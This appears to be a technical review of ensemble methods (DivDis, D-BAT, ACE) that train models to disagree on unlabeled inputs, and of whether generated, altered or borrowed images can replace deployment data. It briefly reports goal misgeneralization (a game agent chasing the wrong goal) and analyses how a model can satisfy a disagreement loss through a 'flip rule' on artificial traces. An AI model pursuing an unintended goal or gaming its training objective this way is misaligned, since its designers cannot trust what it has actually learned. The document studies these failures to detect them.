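# Generated and perturbed inputs as substitutes for deployment data in training diverse ensembles

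## Why do ensembles trained to disagree need unlabeled inputs?

An image classifier learns to name what a picture shows from examples that people have labeled. Suppose the examples are photographs of cows and camels, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand. Two different rules then fit the labels perfectly, one based on the animal and one based on the ground. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this as their running example in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. The training photographs can't settle which rule the classifier should learn, because the rules give different answers only on other kinds of pictures, such as a cow in a desert.

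Labeled data are underspecified when several different rules from inputs to labels, called hypotheses, fit them equally well. For example, if each kind of animal in a set of photos appears against its own background, a classifier can predict the label from either the animal or the background. The animal is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use. The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in training but the designers don't want the model to rely on it. A cow on sand is a mixed-feature input because its two features point to different labels. Lee and colleagues cite a medical example, a chest X-ray collection in which many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can do well on that collection by finding drains, but it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a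 diagnosis.

When more than one rule could predict the labels, training usually arrives at the easier one. This is due to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on artificial data containing one simple but noisy feature alongside complex features that predicted the label without error. The networks used only the noisy feature and ended up with 5% error, and a broad search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) has since proved a version of the effect for one idealized learning problem.

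The same ambiguity matters for systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a trained system competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to bring good results in training. This can occur even when the designers specified the right goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a game-playing agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

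### Why an ordinary ensemble does not help

One way to handle underspecified data is to train several models, called an ensemble, and look at where they differ. Each member is either a separate model or one output "head" of a shared network. In an ordinary ensemble, the members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. This gives too little variety, because every member has the same simplicity bias and tends to learn the same rule.

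Lee and colleagues measured how much each ensemble member relied on each of three input features in a small constructed task. Independently trained members all used roughly the same mix of features, whereas members trained to disagree diverged, each relying more on a single feature. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then tested them on artificial blends of the two digits, including some extrapolated past a pure zero or a pure one. Pairs trained the ordinary way were uncertain only near the boundary between the digits. On images further from the boundary that were unlike anything in training, both models were confident and agreed.

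More careful testing on the same kind of data does not help either, and the reason is close to a matter of definition. Let $p$ be the distribution that the training data come from, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions a model could learn, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the expected loss of a function $f$ on data from $p$. Lee and colleagues define the near-optimal set as

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

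where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Any two functions in this set make nearly identical predictions on data from $p$. A held-out validation set from the same source therefore scores the animal rule and the background rule alike. Nor can a designer force the members apart on the training photographs, since the correct label of each one is known and two members can give different answers only if one of them is wrong.

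Unlabeled inputs from somewhere else remove that conflict. With no label attached, two members can differ on a photograph and both still fit everything the designers have actually told them. The unlabeled inputs also make the problem finite. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they give the same answer on every input in the unlabeled set, so that comparing functions becomes comparing lists of predictions. (This cuts the other way too: if the unlabeled set holds nothing but cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal rule and the background rule count as one and the same.)

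Damien Teney and colleagues tried to get diversity without extra inputs by penalizing pairs of models whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input. Lee and colleagues tested this penalty on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label equally well in training. On coarse collages 16 pixels across, 16 separate models trained with the penalty did about as well as four heads trained to disagree on unlabeled collages. At 32 pixels, the models trained with the penalty recovered only the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four pictures, and stayed at chance on the other three. Pagliardini and colleagues also got poor results, and suspect that two networks can respond to their inputs in formally different ways while still encoding identical information. However, Teney's group used up to 96 models, and with that many the penalty beats disagreement training on the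 original collages.

The 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a similar limit. It describes a technique that constrains a network's singular vectors during training. The technique overcame simplicity bias on MNIST-CIFAR, a standard test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, but became ineffective on harder tasks and larger architectures. A later version that penalized similarity between models directly did not appear to help language models. The thesis suggests that these methods need a way to pick out structured subsets of the data on which to look for different solutions. A good set of unlabeled inputs serves a very similar purpose.

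### DivDis: several heads on one network

Two methods from 2022 remain the standard reference points. Both train ensemble members to predict differently on a set of unlabeled inputs, which can be called the disagreement set. Both also have two stages. Diversification trains members that fit the labeled data and disagree elsewhere, and disambiguation then selects one member using extra information, such as a few new labels.

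DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains a single network with a shared body and several heads, usually two. Each training step draws one batch of labeled training inputs and one batch of unlabeled inputs from the target distribution, the one the model will face in use. With two heads, it then adjusts the network to reduce

$$\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}(f_2)\big] + \lambda_1 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_1, f_2) + \lambda_2 \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_2)\big].$$

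Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th head, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the designers choose. With more than two heads, the middle term covers every pair. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labeled batch, which is low when the head gives a high probability to the correct label. This loss keeps every head consistent with the training data.

The middle term does the diversifying. It measures the mutual information between two heads, that is, how much the prediction of one reveals about the prediction of the other:

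$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is head $i$'s prediction on an unlabeled input. The joint distribution $p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)$ gives how often each pair of predictions occurs across the batch, and $p(\hat{y}_i) \otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ gives how often each pair would occur if the two heads' predictions were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the gap between these two distributions and is zero when they match.

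Suppose an unlabeled batch contains four photographs: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand. If both heads use the background, they both predict "cow" for two photographs and "camel" for the other two, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, each of the four possible pairs of predictions occurs once, as expected from independent heads, and the loss is zero. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving one head off the background.

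Rewarding opposite answers instead of independence would not ensure that the heads use different features. Lee and colleagues point out that a head can invert every answer of another head on the target data while using the same feature. Mutual information detects this dependence, since the inverted pair also scores 0.69.

There is a cheap way to cheat, though. A head that labels every unlabeled photograph "cow" is statistically independent of any other head. The last term guards against this:

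$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the label frequency the designers expect in the target data, often just copied from the training labels. The term keeps each head's overall mix of answers reasonable. It seems to be useful without being essential. On the Waterbirds-CC test described below, accuracy in the worst group was 77.5% without it and 82.4% with it, and the error bars overlap.

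In a two-dimensional toy problem, the heads first learned similar rules. Cross-entropy fell and mutual information rose for about the first hundred steps, after which the heads' decision boundaries came to use different features. Each training step takes roughly twice as much compute as an ordinary one because the network must process a second batch.

### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues start from a worst-case argument. They assume that some rule fits both the training data and the deployment data. Since nobody knows which of the rules that fit the training data also fits the deployment data, the deployment error of a first model $h_1$ can be as large as its greatest disagreement with any of these rules, but no larger. It therefore makes sense to find the rule that fits the training data and disagrees with $h_1$ the most.

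D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) does this in sequence. The first model gets ordinary training, which will normally land it on the shortcut. With $h_1$ held fixed, a second model $h_2$ then learns by minimizing

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}} \mathcal{L}(h_2(x), y) + \alpha \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}} \mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2).$$

$\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the labeled training set, with inputs $x$ and labels $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. $\hat{\mathcal{D}}_{\text{ood}}$ is the disagreement set (the subscript means "out of distribution"), and $\tilde{x}$ is one of its inputs. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much disagreement counts against fitting the labels. For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement loss is

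$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\left( p^{(0)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}} \, p^{(1)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} + p^{(1)}_{h_1,\tilde{x}} \, p^{(0)}_{h_2,\tilde{x}} \right),$$

where $p^{(y)}_{h,\tilde{x}}$ is the probability that model $h$ gives to class $y$ on input $\tilde{x}$. The sum inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would name different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both put 90% on "cow", that chance is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.7. If the second model puts only 10% on "cow", the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss drops to about 0.2.

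With more than two classes, the method treats one model's top answer as one class and combines all the others into a second. Each additional model has to disagree with the earlier ones on average. The formula allows all the models to be trained at once, but Pagliardini and colleagues found that unstable, and in their toy problem it produced two models of middling complexity and lost the simplest solution. They want to keep the simplest solution because nobody knows in advance which feature is the shortcut, and the simple rule is sometimes right.

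The best value of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to one millionth across experiments. Larger networks generally needed a smaller value because they have the capacity to disagree on the unlabeled inputs without changing how they classify the training data.

The two groups disagree about what diversity is. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" because it treats two models that contradict each other on every unlabeled input as having no diversity. Lee and colleagues use it for that reason. Each view is right for some disagreement sets. Which loss does better depends on how often the two features conflict in the unlabeled inputs.

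### What real target data achieved

The clearest comparison uses Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. All but 240 of its 4,795 training images show the bird on the matching background. Lee and colleagues removed those 240 to make Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation"), so the background perfectly predicts the label in training. They used the original validation images, which include birds on mismatched backgrounds, as the unlabeled disagreement set. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

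| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 7.0% |
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, then selection of the best member | 36.0% |
| Ensemble with the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

All the ensembles had two members. The single model comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, so the gap between 7.0% and 34.8% probably deserves little weight. The more informative result is that selecting the better member of a plain ensemble gave only a small gain, from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to rely on the bird. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, call diversification the more critical stage because if the ensemble lacks the intended rule, no amount of extra information in the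 second stage can recover it.

Existing methods for shortcut problems also did badly. Group DRO, which gives extra weight in training to the groups on which a model performs worst, reached 47.1%. Such methods need at least a few training images that break the pattern, and this training set had none.

D-BAT made similar gains when its disagreement set came from the test distribution. Pagliardini and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that each digit had its own color in training and a random one in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3% of the test images right, close to chance for ten digits, and the better D-BAT model got 90.2%. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of household and office objects and no deliberately added shortcut, the change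 from 50.4% to 51.1% was within the noise.

Later tests suggest that the headline numbers for DivDis and D-BAT show what the methods can do under good conditions. Benoit and colleagues reran both on Waterbirds-CC with a range of network architectures and pretraining methods. Using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, leaving DivDis at 49.4% and D-BAT at 57.1%. Training more members did not close the gap. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested both on ordinary Waterbirds, with the 240 exceptions left in. DivDis averaged 67.7% in the worst group and D-BAT 33.1%, against 51.1% for ordinary training, and D-BAT's results varied widely from run to run. Their own method, ACE, pushes members apart only on the unlabeled inputs where they already differ most, and it reached 70.9%. (They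 have a patent pending on ACE and some of them work for the company behind it, so an outside replication would be welcome.) Like DivDis and D-BAT, ACE uses unlabeled inputs from the target distribution.

That requirement is easy to meet on a benchmark, whose creators have already collected the unusual cases and only have to hide the labels. It is often hard to meet elsewhere. For example, designers may have to finish a tumor detector before the new hospital has sent any slides. When Armstrong and colleagues applied disagreement training to the coin game, their agent first had to explore 50 levels of the new kind, which is harmless in a game but might not be in other settings. Some deployment conditions are also unforeseen, so designers can't set out to collect examples of them.

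Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for deployment data in the disagreement set. The easiest option is to alter or reuse existing images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) does this with remote-sensing images. It blurs about 30% of each training batch and trains the heads to agree on the clean images and differ on the blurred ones. Another option is to start from a training input and change it until the ensemble members disagree. The most ambitious option is to generate new images with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step and might produce the cow on sand that the training photographs lack.

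## What must a substitute input do to separate two explanations of the labels?

A generated picture of a cow on sand helps only if it changes what the second ensemble member learns. For that to happen, the animal rule and the background rule must give different answers on the picture, and a network must not be able to spot the picture as artificial. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, similarly say that synthetic images should resemble the real data and be at least partly free of the shortcut.

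### Why the two features must conflict

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a small setting. Every input has a color and a shape, each either 0 or 1. Half of the training inputs have color 0, shape 0 and label 0, and the other half have color 1, shape 1 and label 1. Color and shape therefore predict the label equally well, and two of the four combinations of color and shape never appear in training.

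| | Shape 0 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Color 0** | training data, label 0 | no training data |
| **Color 1** | no training data | training data, label 1 |

The first model uses only the color. The disagreement set consists of the two empty cells in equal numbers. On an input with color 1 and shape 0, the first model is certain that the label is 1, so the agreement loss is low only if the second model puts its probability on 0. On an input with color 0 and shape 1, the second model has to answer 1. The average loss over the two cells is

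$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log \hat{P}_2(Y=0 \mid C=1, S=0) - \log \hat{P}_2(Y=1 \mid C=0, S=1)\right],$$

where $C$ is the color, $S$ the shape, $Y$ the label and $\hat{P}_2$ the probability that the second model gives. The loss reaches zero only if the second model is certain of 0 in the first case and of 1 in the second. The training labels settle the other two cells. The second model's answer then equals the shape in every cell, and color has no influence on it.

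The theorem describes the disagreement set as everything outside the training data, but the proof gives weight only to the two mixed cells. The difference matters because a model that disagreed on inputs from the training cells would get their labels wrong.

The disagreement set needs both mixed cells, color 0 with shape 1 and color 1 with shape 0. Four rules fit the training data: "color is 1", "shape is 1", "both are 1" and "at least one is 1". If the set contains color 0 with shape 1 but never the reverse, the second model has to answer 1 on those inputs. That excludes the color rule and the "both" rule, but the shape rule and the "at least one" rule both still fit.

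The same requirement applies to agents that act in an environment. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on "distinguishing levels", where the true goal and the unintended one call for different behavior. The designers don't need to know these levels in advance, but they must be able to train on them after finding them, for example in a simulator. If no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, the method may need other assumptions. It also needs a reliable reward for the true goal on the distinguishing levels, which disagreement training does not need.

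### How many of the inputs should be in conflict

The theorem covers a set made up entirely of mixed-feature inputs. Real sets also contain inputs on which the two features agree. Benoit and colleagues describe this with the spurious ratio. For a data distribution $D$, an intended rule $h^*$ and a shortcut rule $h$, it is the share of inputs on which the two rules give the same label:

$$r = P_{x \sim D}\left[h^*(x) = h(x)\right].$$

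Let $q$ be the share of mixed-feature inputs, on which the two rules conflict. The rules agree on the rest, so $r = 1 - q$. The shortcut is always right at $r = 1$, as in fully underspecified training data, and always wrong at $r = 0$. At $r = 0.5$ it is right half the time, which is chance level with two classes. Because $r$ is defined for a particular shortcut, it also depends on which shortcut the network learns first.

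Benoit and colleagues then ask which ratio suits each method. Their Proposition 1 concerns points in a square, where the intended rule separates left from right and the shortcut separates top from bottom. The training points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the rules agree. Every model is a straight line through the center, and the first model has already learned the shortcut. They train DivDis one model at a time, as in D-BAT, to isolate the effect of the loss, and call this version DivDis-Seq.

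| Spurious ratio of the unlabeled points | Second model from D-BAT | Second model from DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rules always conflict) | the intended rule | a diagonal line |
| 0.5 (rules conflict half the time) | the shortcut with its answers reversed | the intended rule |

D-BAT's loss is lowest when the second model contradicts the first on every unlabeled point. At $r = 0$, the intended rule does this. At $r = 0.5$, half of the unlabeled points lie in the same quarters as the training data, and only the reversed shortcut, which gets every training label wrong, contradicts the first model on every unlabeled point. The proof assumes that the models answer with complete certainty, so a single agreement on an unlabeled point makes the loss infinite, and no choice of the weight $\alpha$ helps.

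The mutual information in DivDis-Seq is lowest when the second model agrees with the first on half of the unlabeled points. The intended rule does this at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0$ it disagrees on all of them, which is too much, and the method settles on a diagonal line that disagrees on half. Between these cases, the angle between the second model's line and the shortcut's line is

$$\beta(r) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\left(\frac{1-2r}{1-r}\right).$$

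This gives 45 degrees at $r = 0$ and about 56 degrees at $r = 0.25$. At $r = 0.5$ it gives 90 degrees, which is the intended rule.

The proposition largely settles the dispute about which loss measures diversity correctly. Pagliardini and colleagues compared the losses on a square whose unlabeled points all lay in the two conflicting quarters, where the mutual information loss does select the wrong diagonal line. Lee and colleagues used unlabeled points from all four quarters, and with those points the same loss selects the right line.

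According to the proof, any ratio above zero should push D-BAT all the way to the reversed shortcut. But when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points, D-BAT's second line turned gradually as the ratio rose. A small neural network showed the same overall pattern, and at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 D-BAT made it misclassify some of its own training data. Ordinary DivDis, for which Benoit and colleagues have no proof, also recovered the intended rule at a ratio of 0.5 and missed it at 0.

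### The same test on images

They repeated the test on MNIST-CIFAR, where each image joins a digit and a photograph. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. The photograph was the intended feature, and the digit was the shortcut. They varied $r$, the fraction of unlabeled images that kept this pairing, then measured accuracy on new images in which digit and photograph were unrelated. D-BAT again did best at $r = 0$ and both versions of DivDis at $r = 0.5$. Moving away from the best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 points. As $r$ approached 1, leaving almost no unlabeled images that broke the pairing, every method's accuracy fell to chance.

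Joining the digits to pictures of coats and dresses gave a similar pattern. Adding ensemble members did not remove it, and neither did retuning the weight on disagreement, even when Benoit and colleagues picked the best weight separately for each ratio.

The ratio had a smaller effect on CelebA-CC, a larger dataset of celebrity faces in which hair color is the intended feature and gender the shortcut. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at $r = 0$, 82.8% at 0.5 and 74.6% at 1, while DivDis-Seq scored 84.8%, 86.1% and 73.2%. Each method peaked at the predicted ratio, but accuracy differed by less than two points between 0 and 0.5, and DivDis-Seq matched D-BAT even at D-BAT's best ratio. Average accuracy can hide large changes in the worst group, so the true sensitivity may be greater. At $r = 1$, accuracy was about 10 points below its peak for D-BAT and 13 for DivDis-Seq, so on this dataset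 having some mixed-feature inputs mattered far more than having the ideal number.

D-BAT's original results also suggest that the method can still work at a ratio of 0.5. Pagliardini and colleagues tested it on digits joined to clothing and on digits joined to vehicles, with the digit chosen at random in the unlabeled images, so $r = 0.5$. The better D-BAT model reached 94.8% on clothing and 73.3% on vehicles, while ordinary training stayed near 50% on both. Their colored-digit test was closer to D-BAT's ideal because it assigned ten colors at random, so the color matched the digit only a tenth of the time and $r$ was about 0.1.

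Daniels and colleagues have since found the same two peaks in a wider test. They call $q$ the mix rate and varied it from 0.1 to 1 on six image and text datasets. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate, which they attribute to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, so the first model doesn't rely on just one of them.

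### A generator that makes one mixed image in five

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures, each showing a clear cow or camel on grass or sand, and only 200 are mixed. Then $q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.8$, which is far from the best ratio for either method.

Suppose the first model uses the background and both models give their answers 90% probability. If the second model also uses the background, D-BAT's agreement loss averages 1.71. If it uses the animal instead, it disagrees with the first model on the 200 mixed pictures and the loss drops to 1.41. Disagreeing on all 1,000 pictures would lower the loss to 0.20, so learning the intended rule achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction. The rest would have to come from the 800 pictures on which animal and background agree, where any disagreement is a mistake. Training on the labels discourages those mistakes as long as a generated cow on grass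 looks like a real one. The outcome then depends heavily on $\alpha$.

This is less of a problem for DivDis. If both classes are equally common and the heads give definite answers, switching one head from a copy of the other to the intended rule lowers the mutual information from 0.69 to 0.19, nearly three quarters of the way to zero. Removing the rest would require the heads to disagree on 300 more pictures, and again all of those disagreements would be mistakes.

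The designers could discard some of the unmixed pictures. Dropping 600 gives $r = 0.5$, and dropping all 800 gives $r = 0$. However, sorting the pictures requires knowing what the shortcut is. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and combining the two losses accordingly.

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, needs only an assumed lower bound on $q$, which sets the share of inputs on which it pushes the members apart. They prove that if the features match perfectly in training and the assumed share is no higher than the true one, the correct set of rules achieves the lowest possible loss. In the example, a bound of 0.1 applies the loss to 100 pictures, and there are enough mixed pictures to make up all 100. A bound of 0.5 applies it to 500 pictures, at least 300 of them unmixed. Their experiments fit this account. With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix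 rate of 0.1, although it did less well as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did poorly at mix rates below 0.5. A low bound seems sensible for a generator that rarely produces new combinations.

### Disagreeing by recognizing artificial inputs

Even a set with an ideal ratio can fail, because generated and altered images often carry traces of the process that made them, such as odd textures, soft edges or leftover noise. A second model can use those traces to disagree with the first without learning the intended feature.

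Let $a(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ has such a trace and $a(x) = 0$ if it does not. Take a first model $h_1$ that uses the shortcut, and construct a second model that copies it on real images and reverses its answer on artificial ones:

$$h_2(x) = \begin{cases} h_1(x) & \text{if } a(x) = 0, \\ 1 - h_1(x) & \text{if } a(x) = 1. \end{cases}$$

In the color-and-shape setting, this "flip rule" gives the following answers.

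| Input | Color | Shape | Color rule | Shape rule | Flip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real, in training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial, in disagreement set | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial, in disagreement set | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Real, met in deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Real, met in deployment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The flip rule and the shape rule both fit the training labels and disagree with the color rule on every artificial input, so both fully satisfy D-BAT's loss. Training uses only the first four rows, where the two rules make the same predictions. They differ on the last two rows, the real mixed-feature inputs for which the designers wanted a second model. The flip rule predicts from color on those inputs. Labeling some of the artificial images would not reveal the problem, because the flip rule gets those right.

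DivDis penalizes a second head that reverses all of the first head's answers, since reversed answers depend on the first head as much as copied ones do. A partial flip avoids this penalty. Suppose the second head copies the first on real images but reverses its answers on half of the artificial ones, chosen by an irrelevant feature such as brightness. If brightness is unrelated to the first head's answers, the two heads are statistically independent on the artificial images and their mutual information is zero. The overall mix of answers also stays balanced, so the term that guards against constant predictions has no effect.

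These rules do even better when the disagreement set contains few mixed-feature inputs. The losses below are for the generator with 200 mixed pictures in 1,000, under the same assumptions as before.

| What the second model does | Pictures on which it disagrees | D-BAT loss | Mutual information in DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the shortcut everywhere | 0 | 1.71 | 0.69 |
| Uses the intended feature | 200 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
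| Flips on all artificial pictures | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Flips on a random half of them | 500 | 0.96 | 0 |

For each method, the model with the lowest loss still uses only the background. With a perfect ratio, the intended rule would at least tie with that model. ACE has the same problem even though it avoids forcing disagreement on inputs whose features agree, because a model that flips its predictions on artificial images can disagree confidently on whichever ones ACE selects.

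Whether a network learns a flip rule in practice depends on how easy the rule is to learn. The shape rule needs only shape, while the flip rule needs color and artificiality in combination. A linear classifier given all three features could compute the shape rule but not the flip rule. A deep network could compute either. In DivDis the heads are linear, but the shared network beneath them can combine the features first. Flipping on half of the images requires something besides color and artificiality, so DivDis may be somewhat less likely than D-BAT to learn a flip rule. This is a guess based on the structure of the rules, not an experimental finding.

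It is harmless for a model to recognize a substitute only by the conflict between its color and shape. If nothing else about the artificial inputs is unusual, reversing the color answer on them gives the shape answer, so the flip rule becomes the shape rule. Substitutes can therefore be distinguishable from training images, but they should differ only in how the features combine.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn of this problem when they discuss D-BAT's limits. They write that a bad choice of disagreement set "can introduce an additional shortcut". D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when it is easier to tell the disagreement set from the training data than to learn another feature. This risk is one reason they used a smaller $\alpha$ for larger networks. The warning also applies to real images, for example if the unlabeled tissue slides come from a hospital whose scanner gives them a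 distinctive tint.

The mathematics of disagreement points the same way. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, treat D-BAT as one of several methods that train a model to agree with a reference on one distribution and disagree on another. They rewrite the objective so that a model of unlimited flexibility can choose its best answer separately for each input. Consider an input on which the first model gives the correct label. Let $p_S(x)$ be its density in the training data and $p_T(x)$ its density in the disagreement set. Disagreeing there costs $p_S(x)$ in training accuracy and gains $\alpha\, p_T(x)$ in disagreement. The best choice is to disagree wherever

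$$\alpha\, p_T(x) > p_S(x).$$

This comparison depends only on which dataset the input probably came from, not on its color or shape. An unrestricted model can therefore reach the optimum by telling the two datasets apart, so only limits on what a model can easily compute can push it to learn a new feature.

Marchant and colleagues also show that, with more than two classes, the losses in two related methods can fail to maximize disagreement even with unlimited data. They propose a loss without this flaw, but it would not prevent flipping, because a model that flips on every artificial input does maximize disagreement.

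Other researchers use the effect on purpose. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains classifiers to fit familiar data and disagree on new data that may have changed, and treats an unusually high rate of disagreement as evidence of change. Marchant and colleagues ran this kind of test on heart-disease records with their own loss. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.908 with ten new records and 1.000 with fifty. A high rate of disagreement can therefore show that a model easily distinguishes new data from familiar data without showing that it has learned a different feature.

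For the same reason, visibly altered images can be good enough for some purposes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, for example, uses blurred images only to train heads whose disagreement flags unfamiliar inputs. A head that simply recognizes blur is not an obvious failure for that purpose. On one dataset, the method was not sensitive to its settings. With two to seven heads and five different weights on disagreement, it wrongly accepted between 36.9% and 40.5% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, and these differences were within the variation between runs. These results are little evidence of whether blurred images could separate an animal from its background.

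### How to detect a model that flips

The most direct test is to measure disagreement on real mixed-feature images that were not used in training. Two members will disagree on nearly all of these images if they use different features, but agree on nearly all of them if one member flips only on artificial inputs. The images don't need labels, as long as we know that their features conflict. Ten photographs of cows on sand would be enough to tell the two cases apart, though they may be too few to train on. If two members disagreed on at least half of such images, the chance of seeing no disagreement in ten of them would be below 0.1%.

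Designers who have no such photographs can still run weaker checks:

- They can inspect generated images on which the features agree. Members that have learned the animal and the background should agree on a generated cow on grass, while a member that flips will often disagree.
- They can pass real training images through the generator, for example by adding some noise and letting a diffusion model remove it. If the content survives but the members start to disagree, they are responding to traces of the generator.
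- They can train a separate classifier to tell real training images from generated ones with the same feature combinations. If it does no better than chance, there is probably no easy trace to exploit. If it succeeds, flipping is possible but not certain.

The last check should leave out mixed-feature images, because a classifier could recognize those by the conflict itself, which is harmless.

Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles to disagree on diffusion-generated images, then scored each member on held-out images from the original datasets, arranged to reveal which feature a model used. They assigned each member to the feature on which it was most accurate. A member that changed its predictions only on generated images would therefore still count as a shortcut user. Most members were counted as shortcut users, but the same was true when the disagreement set contained real images with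 uncorrelated features, so visible traces of the generator can't fully explain this result. The scores also describe members individually and do not show how often pairs of members disagree on real mixed-feature images.

Daniels and colleagues (2025) used another suitable measure. They compared the members' answers with both the intended feature and the shortcut, so an ensemble scored well only if it had learned both. However, their disagreement sets came from the target distribution, so the experiments do not show what happens with artificial inputs. The same measure would test a generated disagreement set if the images used for scoring were real.

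## Can borrowed, altered or reused images replace deployment data?

The simplest substitute for deployment data is a set of real images collected for another purpose, since real photographs carry no traces of a generator. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this with D-BAT, running most of their tests twice, once with unlabeled images that matched the test data and once with a borrowed set that did not.

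### Real images from the wrong distribution

| Test | Borrowed set | D-BAT with matching images | D-BAT with borrowed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | Digits 5 to 9 in random colors | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 0s and 1s joined to other clothing | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 0s and 1s joined to frogs, cats and other things, but no cars or trucks | 73.3% | 58.0% |
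| Tumor detection (Camelyon17) | Tissue images from a different hospital | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The two colored-digit runs were different tasks, so the result doesn't establish that the substitution was perfect, though it looks that way. To keep the borrowed digits separate, Pagliardini and colleagues dropped 5 to 9 from the training and test data, which left the second run with five classes instead of ten. Ordinary training scored 27.1% on that run, compared with 12.3% on the first. In the other three pairs, which are fairer comparisons, the borrowed images kept 86% of the gain over ordinary training on clothing, 66% on tumors and only 34% on cars and trucks.

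These images work slightly differently from a cow on sand. In an image that joins a 0 to a frog, for example, the 0 indicates one of the two labels but the frog indicates neither, so the features don't strictly conflict. D-BAT still pushes the second model to contradict the digit. A model that sorts the frogs and cats by their resemblance to cars and trucks will give answers largely unrelated to the digit, so it will disagree with the first model about half the time, while a copy of the first model never will. That difference may be enough to stop the second model from relying on the digit.

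However, the second model could also reverse the digit's answer whenever the other half of the image isn't a car or truck. This flip rule gets only 50% of the test images right. A tendency towards it might explain why the borrowed pictures helped so much less than real cars and trucks, though this is a guess.

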